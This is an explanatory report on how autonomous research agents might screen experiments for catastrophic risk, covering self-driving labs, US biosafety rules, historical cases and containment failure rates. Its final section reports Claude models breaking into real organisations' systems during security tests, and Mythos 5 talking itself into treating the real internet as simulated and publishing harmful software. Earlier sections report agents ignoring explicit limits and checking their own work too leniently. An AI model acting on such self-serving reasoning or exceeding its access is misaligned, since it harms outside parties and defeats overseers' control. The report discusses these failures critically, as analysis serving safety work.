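# How autonomous research agents should judge whether an experiment could be catastrophic

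## What research agents do and what makes an experiment catastrophic

A research agent is an AI system that chooses, plans and carries out experiments, in a laboratory or on computers, over many steps without a person approving each one. Most of today's research agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can write plans and computer code and read the results. Most of their work so far could not hurt anyone outside the building, such as finding cheaper ways to make a protein, better battery materials, or small improvements to other AI models. But a few experiments could in principle do irreparable damage far beyond the laboratory. Scientists have argued over such experiments since the 1940s. In judging them, they assumed that a person would choose the experiment, and usually that other people would have time to object.

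### The research cycle

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early-stage drug discovery. The software first predicts the results of a range of possible experiments and picks the ones that look most useful. Robots run these experiments, instruments measure the results, and the software revises its predictions to fit the measurements before picking again. King does not count robots that only move samples as self-driving laboratories, because the system must also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

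In 2026 a language model can choose which experiments to run. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 wrote experimental designs as digital files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, a program then checked that each design was scientifically sound and that the machines could physically run it, robots in Boston did the work, and the results went back to the model. The system ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Checking that an experiment is sound and feasible does not establish whether it is dangerous.

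Autonomous labs still call people in, though mostly for mechanical trouble. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and X-ray new materials. If a rack jams or a sample spills, everything stops and the system sends an e-mail and a Slack message to a sleeping graduate student, who logs in from bed to look through the cameras.

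A computational research agent works the same way but without robots. It writes code, launches runs, reads the results and chooses the next run. Some agents also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent with an instruction document repeatedly came up with its own question and produced a finished paper with no research input from people, although AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty.

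Checking such work afterwards can be hard. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, most of them built on language models. They found that 83% had public code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Anyone trying to work out why an agent thought a run was safe would want those records.

### AutoDNA

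The fullest laboratory example so far is AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026. It turns a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, describes how six specialised agents divide the work. A planning agent drafts possible procedures with help from a literature-search agent, and drops any that need reagents the laboratory lacks. A programming agent writes the code that controls the instruments. Another agent schedules and runs that code, then reports the results to the planning agent, which decides whether to try again. If the results are disappointing, another agent proposes explanations.

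In one task, the agents improved a method of making DNA. They changed the recipe over several rounds until its results matched the best that human experts had published, and they stopped when a faster version began to lower the yield. Nobody had given them a list of variables to explore. This makes safety review harder, because a committee cannot approve experiments in advance if the agents choose them as they go.

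The longest demonstration stored a short text in DNA and recovered it exactly, using 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). People cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. The refills included 108 pipette tips, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026). *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, with no work on cells or animals.

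People were present throughout the eight days to refill the machine, but that does not mean they were supervising it. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, quoted by Turner, objected that once the operation starts "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, nearly conceded the point, replying that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to pause experiments in progress.

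AutoDNA does have one safeguard, which is to run the generated code in a simulation before acting. In one case, the simulation caught an instruction to take a reading before the sample was in the instrument. James Zou, who wrote the commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper, warned that this kind of operational safety is not biosecurity, and that someone should also screen the proposed experiments.

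### How good the agents are

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested research judgement using the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each question went to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a top conference.

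The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the researchers the team polled beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the agents had made little progress on the actual questions.

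How the agents failed matters more here than their scores. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a handful of signals, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents broke explicit rules about page length and time. When AI reviewers disagreed about a draft, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. When the criticism concerned the foundations of the work, they added caveats and carried on.

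A safety argument, the reasoning behind a conclusion that an experiment is safe enough, often has the same structure as the conclusion Nguyen objected to. Somebody looks for ways the experiment could go wrong, finds none, and infers that there are none. An agent that makes that leap about a statistical signal might well make it about a hazard, although Kirgis and colleagues did not test this.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The team also planned to repeat the test with newer models. Still, *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. In that study, agents had to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had proposed. The agents checked their own work too leniently, backed out of dead ends too rarely and reduced the scope of the task without being told to. As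 of the end of 2026, agents can carry out long, complicated experiments with little help, but there is much weaker evidence that they can judge what the results mean.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is harm that is very large, spreads beyond the people and place of the experiment, and cannot be undone. An explosion that kills everyone in a laboratory is terrible, but it is not a catastrophe because the harm stays in the laboratory. A microbe that escapes and settles in the soil might be impossible to recall, but it is not a catastrophe if it does no great damage.

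A catastrophe mechanism is a specific chain of steps by which an experiment could lead to catastrophe. Showing that any one step can't happen rules the mechanism out, so a vague worry is much easier to examine once it is written down this way. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the mechanisms proposed in physics generally depend on phenomena that have no evidence behind them but don't, at first sight, contradict known laws.

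Kent also insists on distinguishing a risk estimate from a risk bound. An estimate is a figure for how probable the catastrophe is, while a bound is a figure that the probability does not exceed. If someone shows that the chance of disaster is below one in a million, the true chance could be nearly that high, far lower, or zero.

Catastrophic side effects differ from ordinary laboratory accidents and from misuse. In an ordinary accident, something departs from the plan, as when the A-Lab spilled a sample, and the damage stays local. In misuse, somebody wants the harm. A catastrophic side effect can result from an experiment that is done for a good reason and runs exactly as designed. The categories overlap, since a spill can begin a catastrophe if the spilled material can spread. A person or system has to assess what the experiment could do, because a simulation like AutoDNA's would pass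 a dangerous experiment if its code was correct, and a check on the user's intentions would pass it if the user meant well.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

As far as Kent could establish, the first catastrophe mechanism anyone seriously considered came up at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Scientists there worried that an explosion might start fusion reactions in the atmosphere or the oceans, each setting off more until the air or the water was gone.

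The physicist Emil Konopinski and colleagues analysed the question using well-established physics. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen nuclei in the air to sustain a spreading reaction, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. Reactions in clouds of steam thrown up from the oceans looked even less dangerous. However, they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Kent regards the analysis as a fairly definitive refutation. It gives no numerical probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which a reader could calculate one.

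Arthur Compton, one of the senior scientists on the bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent infers that Compton did say this, since he never seems to have corrected the story and had every reason to if it was false. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the matter through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise. He thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

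Bethe is surely right that the number has no basis as a risk estimate. An estimate that lands just under a limit someone chose beforehand should raise suspicion. But if the report is accurate, Compton, who had real influence over the test, was willing to run a three-in-a-million risk of ending the world, and had settled on that limit without any public discussion.

### Why counting failures does not help

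People estimate the risk of most hazards from past events. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn down from records of previous fires. There is no such record for catastrophes as large as those considered here. Before the first atomic bomb test, there were no earlier tests to learn from, and the worst possible outcome would have left no survivors to record it.

A long run of safe experiments gives only an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose each experiment has the same probability *p* of causing one. The chance of getting through *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when *p* is above about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, then, *n* safe experiments rule out only probabilities above about 3/*n*. To show in this way that a bomb test met Compton's limit, the Americans would have needed about a million tests without a catastrophe. The 36,000 protein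 tests, if treated as evidence of this kind, would give a bound of about one in 12,000. Kent, discussing the safety of particle colliders, writes that such a negative result "tells us nothing about the actual value of the risk".

Even that bound assumes that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Research agents exist largely to try things nobody has tried before, so the assumption is weakest where people would most like to rely on it. In those cases, the risk has to be judged from theory about the mechanism, or from evidence of similar processes that have already happened in nature.

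### What changes when an agent decides

The physicists at Los Alamos had one experiment to worry about and time to study it. Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Pausing a system like that for an afternoon's review would delay experiments that would take a human researcher weeks, which makes it tempting to skip the review.

The number of experiments matters as well as speed. If each of 36,000 experiments carried a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 36 in a million, or twelve times Compton's limit. Nearly all real experiments carry no such risk, and there is no reason to think the protein tests did. But an agent that runs tens of thousands of experiments has many more chances to come across one that carries such a risk, and it has to recognise it among the others.

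A human institution gets some protection from the fact that its members have different training and make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a certain hazard one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model, given the same information, may all miss it together, in which case the second and third reviews add almost nothing.

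Some evidence suggests that even different models share blind spots. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their two projects with an OpenAI model and different supporting software, nearly all of the original failures recurred. This was a single rerun, and it tested research quality, not safety. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, also cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, and work in which teams of agents did worse than their best member. A laboratory that adds agents to check its experiments should not assume that it is getting more independent opinions.

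## Deciding which experiments need a catastrophe assessment

Nobody could write a full safety argument for each of the 36,000 protein tests in the Ginkgo project, and almost none of the tests need one. A laboratory needs screening, a quick first check that picks out the few experiments that need a full catastrophe assessment. Biologists have worked on this problem for decades, and their rules are the best place to start.

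### How biosafety rules sort experiments

In its guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA that somebody has joined together from separate pieces), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) tells investigators to first find the microbe's risk group, which depends on what the microbe does to healthy adults. Group 1 microbes do not make them ill. Group 2 microbes cause illness that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 microbes cause serious or deadly illness that doctors may be able to prevent or treat. Group 4 microbes cause serious or deadly illness that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat.

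The investigator then considers what the experiment will do with the microbe, how much of it there will be, how it spreads and how long it survives outside a host. The result is a containment level, from 1 (an ordinary laboratory with open benches) to 4 (a sealed suite). The level often has the same number as the risk group, but it can be higher or lower. NIH calls the assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

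A separate set of tiers determines who has to approve the work. They take their names from sections of the guidelines.

| Tier | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-F | Nobody (exempt) | Buying genetically modified rodents |
| III-E | The biosafety committee receives notice as work starts | Creating modified rodents that need only the lowest containment |
| III-D | The committee approves first | Modifying microbes from risk groups 2 to 4 |
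| III-C | The committee approves first | Putting modified DNA into human volunteers |
| III-B | The committee and an NIH office approve first | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins |
| III-A | The committee and the NIH director approve first | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make disease harder to control |

The boundary of the exempt tier matters most for research agents because no committee has to review exempt work. According to MTSU's *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026), synthetic DNA is exempt if it cannot replicate in any living cell, is not designed to insert itself into other DNA and does not produce an extremely potent toxin. AutoDNA's demonstrations, which involved DNA but no cells, would probably have been exempt in the United States.

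An agent that chooses its experiments as it goes could start with exempt work and decide, a few rounds later, to put the DNA into a living cell. That step might need approval, and a check made only at the start of the project would miss it, so screening has to happen before each experiment. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) sensibly tells researchers to register their work with the committee if they are unsure which category applies.

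### The US policies on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Dual-use research could help people do harm as well as good. In May 2024 the White House published a single policy on both. The policy required extra review for work that involved certain pathogens or toxins and could be expected to have certain results. Virginia Tech's list of those results includes making a pathogen harder to detect, more resistant to treatment or able to infect different hosts. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the pathogens, toxins and experiments that need review.

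The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The order also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The following month, NIH defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

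The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026. Seven outcomes trigger it, including making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, and bringing back an extinct one. The federal government will not fund research that aims at such an outcome, or runs a substantial risk of it, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might have such an outcome goes to an independent review body, which is supposed to answer within 90 days. Investigators must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, keep checking as it proceeds, and stop if the answer changes.

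Most of this system was not yet running in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, kept all previously flagged projects paused until the agency issued its own requirements, which were due by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes still listed the policy under future changes and included no NIH guidance.

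The NIH guidelines are due for replacement too. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed a policy covering biohazards whether or not anyone has modified their DNA, and asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point for modified organisms. An NIH comparison (2026) shows that the proposal would let single committee members approve some lower-risk work, which the current rules forbid. Comments closed on October 19, and NIH is still considering the draft.

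In December 2026, the 2024 version of the NIH guidelines still applies, and the May 2024 policy is no longer in force. Its successor is official, but guidance for it is still pending, and the flagged projects remain paused in the meantime.

None of these rules was written for research agents, and the gaps are large. The July 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves foreign entities of concern, though it does apply once somebody proposes to make an organism designed on a computer. It also defines "potential" to exclude results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. This keeps the workload down, but a catastrophe assessment is largely about such results. An expert could reasonably call a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people highly unlikely, yet it amounts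 to 1,000 expected deaths.

### Lists and properties

Some of these rules require review if the work involves a pathogen or toxin named on a list. Others require it if the experiment has a certain property, meaning something it does or could do. The current NIH guidelines use both kinds of trigger. Their risk groups are lists, but since 2024 they have also had a specific entry for gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population by raising their own chance of being inherited.

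A list of dangerous pathogens is quick to check and hard to argue with, which matters a lot for agents that check their own work too leniently. But somebody has to recognise a danger before they can list it, so a list can't include a virus that hasn't been designed yet. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a virus not seen in nature.

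Properties can cover things nobody has made yet. Five are especially relevant to catastrophe:

- self-replication
- spread between hosts or machines
- release into open systems such as soil, the sea or the internet
- conditions not found in nature
- effects that nobody can recall

The first two properties allow a small accident to grow. The third gives it somewhere to grow, the fourth means past experience is no longer reassuring, and the fifth makes the harm permanent. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether an experiment has each property, and people disagree.

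The July 2026 policy has already run into this problem. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the categories are broad enough to hinder responses to outbreaks.

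### Mousepox, mirror life and the Morris worm

Three well-known cases show what each kind of trigger would have caught.

In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had modified the mousepox virus, hoping to develop a virus that would control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. Instead, the modified virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, including some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the obvious worry was that a similar change to smallpox might defeat smallpox vaccines.

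Screening by risk group would not have flagged the experiment, because risk groups rank microbes by the disease they cause in people. Today's NIH guidelines would probably still have required a committee to review it, since they cover tests of modified viruses in animals. The July 2026 policy names the outcome that occurred, the loss of a vaccine's protection. But whether the policy would have applied in advance depends on what experts expected, and the team expected a different result. Two other immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, later argued in the same journal that earlier work made the result predictable, which would mean that the information was available but nobody had combined it.

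Checking for the five properties does not require predicting the result. The virus replicated and could spread between mice, which would have been enough to flag the experiment. But the properties would also flag a great deal of harmless virology, so flagging this experiment is weaker evidence of their usefulness than it seems.

Mirror life is a harder test because nobody has made it yet. Many of life's molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria, and could then spread unchecked through the environment. They thought making one was at least a decade away,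 and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

The standard method handles this case badly. For an organism assembled from several sources, NIH first considers the risk groups of the sources and then the functions of the genes. A mirror version of a harmless gut bacterium could look safe by both criteria, because the danger comes from the handedness of its molecules. NIH does warn that a new combination can be riskier than its parts, but a reviewer would have to recognize how that warning applied to a mirror bacterium.

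The July 2026 policy covers mirror organisms by naming them in a footnote, which in effect puts a one-item list inside a policy based on outcomes. The footnote is useful, but it came a year and a half after the warning. Somebody asking about the five properties would not have needed the warning, because a mirror bacterium would replicate, it would be unlike anything in nature, and nobody would know how to get it back.

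In the third case, on November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. According to evidence at his trial, he meant to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and tried to keep the program from slowing anything down. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would defeat it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven.

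Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a machine already had a copy. A machine checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, each using processor time and looking for more machines. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Administrators cleaned up within days, so this was not a catastrophe.

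A screen based on properties would have flagged the Morris worm for four reasons: it copied itself, spread between machines, ran on an open network and was designed to be hard to remove. Nobody would have needed to work out the consequences of the one-in-seven rule. Biosafety rules would not have covered the worm, and a list of known malicious programs would not have included one that Morris had just written.

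Screening by properties works better in all three cases, although it's easy to choose good properties once the cases are known. Lists are still useful for clearing experiments. An appendix to the NIH guidelines exempts much work with a few familiar laboratory organisms, such as baker's yeast and a standard strain of *E. coli*, with stated exceptions. A screen can flag experiments by their properties and then clear those that such a list covers. An agent should not be able to clear an experiment just because nothing in it appears on a list of dangers.

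### Questions to answer before each experiment

An agent can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each question below, and "unknown" should count as "yes". A "no" needs evidence from outside the agent's own reasoning, such as a measurement, a supplier's record or a setting that someone else controls, because otherwise the answer is only the agent's opinion.

1. **Could anything in the experiment make more of itself?** This includes organisms, programs and chain reactions, such as the one the Los Alamos physicists feared in the air. For biological work, the evidence is a complete list of materials with the identity of each confirmed. For software, it is an inspection of the code plus a limit on new processes that the agent cannot change.

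2. **Could it pass from one host or machine to another?** The agent needs test results for the actual strain, since a modified organism may behave differently from its parent. For software, it needs a list from the system's administrator of every machine and account the program can reach.

3. **Will anything enter an open system?** The evidence is an account of everything that leaves, including waste, exhaust air, shipped samples and network traffic. This question is about planned releases. Accidental escapes need a separate check.

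4. **Does it create conditions, materials or organisms that nature has not produced?** A "no" needs a specific natural example that is at least as extreme. The agent's failure to find anything unusual about the experiment is not evidence.

5. **If it went wrong, would the effects be impossible to undo?** The evidence for a "no" is a method of reversal that somebody has tried under similar conditions. Morris had a plan for stopping his worm, but it depended on the network that the worm was clogging.

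A practical rule would flag an experiment if the answer to either of the first two questions is "yes" or "unknown", unless the experiment stays within a list of work already known to be safe. It would also flag an experiment that combines an open system or unnatural conditions with effects that nobody could undo. This rule would catch all three historical cases and let most of the A-Lab's work through. Flagging every experiment with a single "yes" would stop the A-Lab every night on the fourth question alone, because the lab exists to make materials that nobody has made before. The rule proposed here is untested on real agents.

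### Whether dropping a pencil could end the world

An old objection to this kind of caution is that an agent that took it seriously would never do anything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so if a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify an assessment, every act needs one.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) reply that the decision should depend on the difference in risk between acting and not acting. Suppose the chance of the world ending is *p* if someone drops the pencil and *q* if they don't. With *N* lives at stake, dropping it adds (*p* − *q*) × *N* expected deaths. There is no plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil destroys the world, so we have no reason to think *p* is larger than *q*. Holding on to the pencil might equally set off the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out, however large *N*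 is.

They do not cancel when there is a plausible mechanism. A mirror bacterium could spread because its molecules have the wrong handedness for natural defences, and there is no comparable story in which failing to make one has the same effect. Here *p* is larger than *q*, if only slightly, and the size of *N* begins to matter. (Not doing an experiment can cost lives in ordinary ways, for instance by delaying a vaccine, but that is a loss to weigh in the assessment and no reason to skip it.)

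This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the word "plausible". An agent could repeat the "proof by example" fallacy and conclude that the risks cancel because it had thought of no mechanism. It is safer to ask about the experiment's properties first. Pencils do not replicate, spread or create unnatural conditions, and people have dropped a great many of them. If an experiment does have such properties, the agent should not clear it just because it cannot think of a mechanism.

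### A thousand false alarms

Even an excellent screen will mostly flag harmless experiments. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, and a screen catches 99% of dangerous proposals while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, along with about 1,000 safe ones. Any given flag therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being right.

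The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on how common dangerous proposals are, which nobody has measured. In a virology laboratory where one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, the same screen gives only about ten false alarms for each true one. In a laboratory where one in ten million is dangerous, it gives about 100,000.

At the pace of the protein project, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 360 false alarms in two months, or six a day. If a person spent an hour on each, 1,000 false alarms would take about 25 working weeks. A 90-day review of each would not be feasible.

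The US pause on gain-of-function research may show how broad triggers without a quick second stage can delay low-risk work. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects halted since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that others involve antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Critics consider these projects low-risk and blame a vague rule for halting them. If they are right, the projects have waited more than a year to be cleared as false positives.

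A second, slower check therefore has to remove nearly all the false alarms while keeping nearly all the dangerous proposals. If it also catches 99% of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, it cuts 1,000 false alarms to about ten, few enough for people to review. The two checks together then catch about 98% of dangerous proposals.

That calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so a second copy of the same model is a poor choice. The second check needs different evidence, such as the materials list, the machine instructions and the results of earlier rounds, and preferably a different kind of reviewer. The screen is for detecting worrying properties, while in the second check the reviewer writes out the most plausible catastrophe mechanism step by step and looks for a step to rule out. If the reviewer can rule one out, it records the reason and lets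 the experiment go ahead. Otherwise, the experiment waits for a full assessment.

Reviewers can assess many experiments in groups. For example, thousands of protein tests that use the same ingredients and equipment raise the same questions, so a reviewer can clear them together, within stated limits on materials and quantities. The agent then needs a new review only to go outside those limits. This could reduce six flags a day to a few a month, but the limits have to be tight enough to exclude anything dangerous.

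Only experiments flagged by the first check reach the second, so the second can't catch dangerous ones that the first missed. It therefore makes sense to set the first check to flag too many experiments. Under the July 2026 policy, the review body may audit up to 25% of the cases each year in which investigators said their work was not covered. But in the example above, only about one cleared proposal in ten million is dangerous, so an audit would almost never find one. It could still show whether the agent had real evidence for its "no" answers.

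After months of false alarms, even a conscientious reviewer may start approving flagged proposals without reading them. The error rate would hardly change, because approving every flagged proposal would be right 999 times out of 1,000. The laboratory can test for this by slipping in invented proposals that it knows to be dangerous, with a safeguard to make sure they never run, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

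## Checking whether the effects can leave the laboratory or the computer

Many experiments that screening flags are still safe because the organism never leaves a sealed room or the program never leaves an isolated computer. Containment means the physical, biological or software barriers meant to keep an experiment's effects inside. A research agent's instructions will often state that the work is contained, and the agent may repeat this in its safety argument without checking it. Whether the work is contained is a question of fact, and both laboratories and AI companies have sometimes got it wrong.

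### How often laboratory containment fails

According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a study covering 2000 to 2021 found 309 laboratory infections and escapes, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff caused 69.3% of these incidents. Three-quarters of the escapes involved pathogens from risk group 3, the second most dangerous group.

Pathogens have escaped even from high-containment laboratories. Around the time of the 2003 SARS epidemic, the virus got out of such laboratories in six documented cases: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single laboratory in China. The Taiwanese case came from a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind.

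The true number of incidents is certainly higher than 309. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews earlier lists of accidents and finds none complete, partly because they depend on laboratories to report their own accidents.

Canada's figures give a better idea of the scale because reporting is mandatory there. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 in which somebody was definitely exposed. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine exposures that led to illness. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens.

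Canada's nine cases in six years are about 1.5 a year, and the worldwide figure of 309 is about 14 a year. If the worldwide figure were complete, Canada would have a tenth of the cases with half a percent of the world's people. It is much more likely that other countries miss most of their cases.

Some evidence is reassuring. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* says many experts think escapes are unlikely where regulation is well developed and strictly enforced. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* says American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to anyone else. But 11 infections are too few to rule out a substantial risk of spread. If each had a 24% chance of spreading, there would still be about a 5%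 chance that none of the 11 would spread.

### How small escape rates add up

Suppose each laboratory has a probability *p* of an escape in any year, and escapes are independent. Over *n* laboratory-years (the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years), the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance over ten years.

| Escape rate per laboratory-year | 1 laboratory | 100 laboratories | 3,000 laboratories |
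|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 26% |

The last column is realistic. The United States alone had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, and the world had several thousand.

A laboratory's own history can't show which row it belongs in, because even thirty years without an escape would rule out only rates above about one escape every ten years.

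An escape is also only one step toward a catastrophe. The pathogen still has to infect somebody, spread to others and keep spreading despite efforts to stop it, and most pathogens would fail at one of these steps. The agent should multiply the escape rate by the chance of each later step, using figures for that particular pathogen.

AI could increase the number of escapes. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argued this in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy think tank GovAI. They expect AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work and the number of people attempting it. They expect some of the newcomers to be in a "gray zone" of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and others who mean no harm but work outside the usual safety rules or at their margins. They want a registry of accidents and near misses involving AI, and containment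 standards for self-driving laboratories that include conditions for halting an experiment.

Robots don't get tired or skip steps, so automation could make each experiment safer, but running more experiments could cancel that gain. If automation removed every procedural error, and the 69.3% figure applied everywhere, it would cut incidents by more than two-thirds for the same amount of work. Doing a little over three times as much work would bring the number back up, and the A-Lab's speed-up is already far larger than that. Automation also would not remove every error. An agent can write a bad procedure, and people still have to go in to clear jams and take out waste, which is when they are most exposed.

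### Four tests that reached real systems

The best evidence for work on computers comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models acted on other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

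Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that nobody had checked for the error, and that neither the company nor the contractor that built the tests knew of it until a review of 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, about one in 23,500, a model had broken into real organisations' systems. These runs made up three incidents, and in August Anthropic found a fourth that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, also found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own tests. Such failures seem rare, but companies run so many tests that some still happen.

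Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The statement about internet access did not add a second layer, because it was true only if the configuration was right. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat the real internet as part of the exercise.

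### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs solely from their statements. It now identified two problems. The models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

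Anthropic was most worried about a model called Claude Mythos 5. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan to publish a piece of harmful software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided the internet was probably simulated and published the software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software for threats.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence, the researchers showed separate instances of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems, which suggests that the model was able to read the evidence correctly. During the run itself, however, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

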